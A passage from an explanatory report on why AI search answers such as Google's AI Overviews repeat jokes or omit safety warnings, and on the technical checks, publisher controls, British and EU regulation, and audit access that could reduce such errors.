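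Keeping conditions fails if the source never had any, or if the engine cut them off before the model began to write. A hazard rule covers that gap by adding a warning whatever the sources contain. If a draft mentions both chlorine bleach and vinegar, for example, a program inserts a sentence:

> Never use bleach and vinegar together or one after the other, because they release chlorine gas.

The program looks only at the draft, so it doesn't matter how the two products got there. Alexa's advice on mouldy washing machines would have triggered the rule whether the fault lay in the article or in Alexa's summary of it. ChatGPT's recipe for cleaning bins would have triggered it too, although that answer apparently had no web source at all. The list need not be enormous. Twenty household products make

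$$\frac{20\times 19}{2}=190$$

pairs, which a chemist could work through in a few days.

A rule like this misses any hazard that isn't on its list. A list of cleaning mixtures wouldn't include replacing table salt with sodium bromide, and catching the Quelladol answer would require a separate table of maximum doses. Some hazards also depend on the reader. If someone with pancreatic cancer asks about fatty food, an overview can't take the cancer into account unless the query mentions it.

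Too many warnings also do harm, as the French poison centres found when people rang about washed and cooked cabbage. The sentence about chlorine gas mostly avoids this problem because it names one danger and how to prevent it. General advice such as "Call a poison centre if in doubt" prompts calls from people who are in no danger.

The case for hazard rules relies more on logic than on trials. Google wrote in 2024 that it had "strong guardrails" for health, but the health change it described affected when overviews appear, not which warnings they include.

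### Checking in both directions

Claim verification starts from the answer and looks for each statement in the cited pages. A reverse check starts from the pages and looks for each warning in the answer. As formulas:

$$\text{support}=\frac{\text{statements in the answer that the sources back}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{source conditions that the answer keeps}}{\text{source conditions attached to advice the answer uses}}$$

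The retention score counts only the warnings relevant to the answer. A hospital page on Quelladol may contain thirty warnings, but an answer about how often to take a tablet needs only two of them, the daily limit and the exception for kidney disease. The short overview, "Adults can take one Quelladol tablet every four hours", scores 1 out of 1 for support but 0 out of 2 for retention, because it omits both. An engine that required both scores to be high would have to rewrite the answer or withhold it.

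The checker must read the whole page. If it gets only the passage that the model received, a condition stated two paragraphs away is missing from both the passage and the answer, so the retention score looks perfect.

The best evidence on this kind of check comes from medical notes. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and search the note for each, it flagged 36.9% of the notes that had lost a fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. Suppose that overviews behaved the same way and that 200 in every 1,000 had dropped something important:

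- Incomplete overviews flagged: 200 × 0.369 ≈ 74
- Complete overviews flagged: 800 × 0.062 ≈ 50

About 60% of the reverse check's flags would then be right, compared with 2% of the joke detector's. The reverse check is much worse at catching its target, but its target is far more common if the guess of 200 is roughly right. The low completeness scores in health audits suggest that it could be.

The check is too slow to run while somebody waits. Google could run it in advance for common questions and store the approved text. It would then have to stop generating a fresh overview for each search, at least on dangerous subjects, but that seems a small loss.

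### Labels, quotations and admissions of doubt

Few people open links, but a preview or a quotation can show readers the username, the date and the name of the board without a click.

An accurate heading above the quotation would help too, such as "Community Experiences" instead of "Expert Advice".

Some engines may also have begun to flag uncertainty more often. Germain had noticed more AI answers labeled as low-confidence, and Ray had seen Google add advice to read independent reviews before buying something, according to beeweststudio. None of the companies confirmed the change to Germain. Li and Aral's experiment showed that such labels can make readers warier.

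A specific note such as "This tip comes from a single forum comment" would probably be more useful than a general one such as "AI can make mistakes", because it gives the reader information about a particular sentence. The engine could write it without recognising the joke, as long as it detected that only one page supported the tip. Such a note would have suited the glue, hot-dog champion and bassoon examples, but it would fail once other sites had copied the joke.

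### Repairing answers afterwards

Readers can mark an overview with a thumbs up or down, and Google removes answers that violate its content policies. These controls take effect only after someone has read the answer, and often after a few thousand people have.

When Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was drafting rules for Google Search, several publishers asked for something stronger, a complaints process for correcting misattributions. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) rejects the idea as more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to handle complaints about a material fraction of several billion websites. The CMA conceded that publishers can't see the feedback from the thumbs buttons, but thought that it might resolve their concerns, and that they could withdraw the affected pages if it didn't.

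Withdrawing a page is a poor remedy for a publisher whose page was accurate. A charity that withdraws its page on liver tests loses its links in the overview, which may then rely on a worse source. Google told the CMA that withdrawing pages wouldn't solve systemic problems of this kind, since its answers vary from one search to the next.

Publicity has so far worked better than on-screen controls at getting errors fixed. Chatbots gave corrected answers about bixonimania after Nature's report, and Google removed two overviews about the liver after the Guardian's. But publicity is more likely to fix errors that newspapers will cover. The threat of legal action may help people affected by other errors, now that a German court has held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

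### Which controls would have stopped the glue

Google advised people to put glue on pizza in May 2024, drawing on a Reddit comment, and again in June, drawing on Katie Notopoulos's article about eating a pizza made that way. A control that works on one of these sources can fail on the other.

| Control | May: "cheese not sticking to pizza" | June: "how much glue to add to pizza" |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to nonsensical queries | No. The question is sensible | Yes, if the system recognises the query |
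| Limits on satire and forum posts | Yes, at the cost of sincere cooking tips | No. The source was a news site |
| Thread or full article passed to the model | Probably, if the model used it | Probably. The article mocks the advice |
| Conditions kept beside instructions | No. The joke had none | Yes. She told readers not to try it |
| Hazard rule against inedible ingredients | Yes | Yes |
| Claim verification | No. The comment supports the claim | No. The article contains the quantity |
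| Reverse check for lost warnings | No | Yes |
| Quotation with the author's name | The advice stays, but fewer people believe it | The same |
| Reporting and removal | Only after people had seen it | Only after people had seen it |

Only the hazard rule gets a plain "yes" in both columns, but it has to check whether each ingredient is food. A rule that checked for poisons would have missed the original joke, which specified *non-toxic* glue. Even the food check would wrongly flag the edible glue that cake decorators use, unless someone made an exception. The rule also wouldn't catch jokes that aren't about food, such as telling a driver to buy blinker fluid.

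Claim verification fails in both May and June, although it's the check that most resembles Google's promise to show only what web results support. The checks that use more of the page do better in June, because Notopoulos wrote her warning into the article, while the only clue the man on Reddit gave was his name.

### What authors and publishers can do

Website owners can set rules for how search engines treat a page. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* lists them, and several would help with a joke, though none marks a page as satire.

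| Tool | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| `nosnippet` | Keeps a page's text from being direct input for overviews | The page also loses its text preview in ordinary results |
| `data-nosnippet` | Keeps a marked part of a page out of snippets | That part can't attract readers from the results |
| `unavailable_after` | Takes a page out of search results after a set date | Nobody can find the page there later |
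| AI opt-out in Search Console | Keeps a whole site out of Google's AI search features | The site loses its links and visits from those features |

An editor with an April Fools' story could set `unavailable_after` to midday on 1 April, and Google would then drop the story from its results. This would have removed the Cwmbran roundabout story on Ben Black's own site from those results, but not the copy on the national site. A forum could apply `data-nosnippet` to every comment on its joke board, but commenters can't do this themselves because only the site's operator controls its code.

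Some settings can backfire. `max-snippet` limits the number of characters that Google may show or give to the model. In the invented hospital sentence about Quelladol, the words "Adults can take one tablet every four hours" take up 43 characters, and the daily limit follows. A hospital that set `max-snippet` to 50 to protect its work might supply the dose without the daily limit, which is dangerous. Owners who block Google's crawler in robots.txt prevent it from reading any of these other instructions. `max-snippet` also doesn't override separate permission, such as a licence agreement between the publisher and Google.

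The opt-out is newer. Google began testing it in Britain in June 2026, having earlier written in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that new controls mustn't make Search fragmented or confusing. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, it promised not to use a site owner's choice as a ranking signal elsewhere. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that owners either include or exclude their property, which Google includes by default.

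The opt-out is too broad for a single joke. Black would have had to withdraw his whole news site to protect readers from one story. Controls for single pages are due by March 2027, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. The same article reports that opting out could also remove a site from Top Stories boxes that appear inside AI Overviews. The chief executive of one tracking company expects this to happen, but Google hasn't confirmed it. Among the American trending-news results the company followed that had a Top Stories box, 15.5% had the box inside the AI Overview.

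Tobitt (2026) reported in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that new deals with Google bar publishers from opting out, so some may not have that choice.

Opt-outs could make answers worse for readers. Publishers with expensive, carefully edited pages have the most reason to opt out, while people who post jokes for fun have none. If the serious baking sites withdrew and the Soggy Bottom stayed, the withdrawal would create a data void. Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, two researchers quoted by Search Engine Journal, argue on other grounds that a forced opt-out would be ineffective, because it neither protects publishers' business nor gives them a meaningful choice.

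The most useful thing an author can do is put the condition or the joke's label in the same sentence as the advice, because an answer engine may use a passage without the text around it. This requires no code. For example, the label in "In our April Fools' story, Guinness recognised the town" is more likely to survive excerpting than a note at the top of the page. Comic writers won't do this because it ruins the joke, but writers of serious advice lose nothing by it.

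### What regulators require

Britain has gone furthest. The CMA announced that it had imposed its requirement on 3 June 2026 and given Google nine months to comply in full. Google must provide the opt-out, explain how it uses publishers' material, and take reasonable steps to credit that material clearly and accurately in its AI answers, with a clear way to reach it. The rule covers answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, wherever the publisher is.

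An earlier draft would have required Google to ensure and measure the factuality of its answers. Google objected that the figures would reveal sensitive information to competitors and would be no use to publishers. The CMA dropped the reference to factuality metrics, partly because AI answers can't always be completely accurate and partly because it had seen no evidence that Google's were less factual than those of comparable services. Google should still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality, but the public may not see the results.

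Accurate credit, as the rule defines it, also wouldn't have prevented the rocks answer, because the page Google linked to did contain the text.

In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their work out of AI summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). The inquiry is still open, and according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*, it has no legal deadline. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about whether they would use Google's opt-out, and their replies could decide the case, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

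Five French publishers' groups added a complaint in October, with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France that July. Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Like the British rule, the case is about fairness to publishers. A Commission victory might get the Onion paid for its joke about eating rocks without stopping AI Overviews from presenting the joke as advice.

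### Access for auditors

Outsiders can't test most of these controls properly because they see only the finished answer. Several publishers asked the CMA to require an independent audit at the start as a baseline. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and proposed to rely on its internal processes. Under the requirement, Google must publish compliance reports every six months for the first year.

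DeVerna and colleagues don't think companies' own reports are enough, since a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm. They want people to have a right to retrieve their own health conversations with an AI, so they can show them to a doctor. They also want a system that collects harmful exchanges, much as regulators collect reports of drug side effects. And they want independent researchers to have continuing access to the live systems in every language those systems serve. The European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues write that compliance has fallen well short of the law.

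Researchers who studied social networks had trouble getting data or lost their access to it. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) therefore recommends permanent technical access, permission to publish, protection for users' privacy and possibly mandatory audits.

To investigate jokes and lost warnings, auditors would most need a sample of real searches, with the passages the model received for each. They could compare those passages with the original pages to see what was left out, and whether an error arose because the text was cut badly or because the model misread it. Google could remove users' details first, since the audit wouldn't depend on who was searching. A single record from May 2024 would show whether the model that recommended glue ever received the name Fucksmith.
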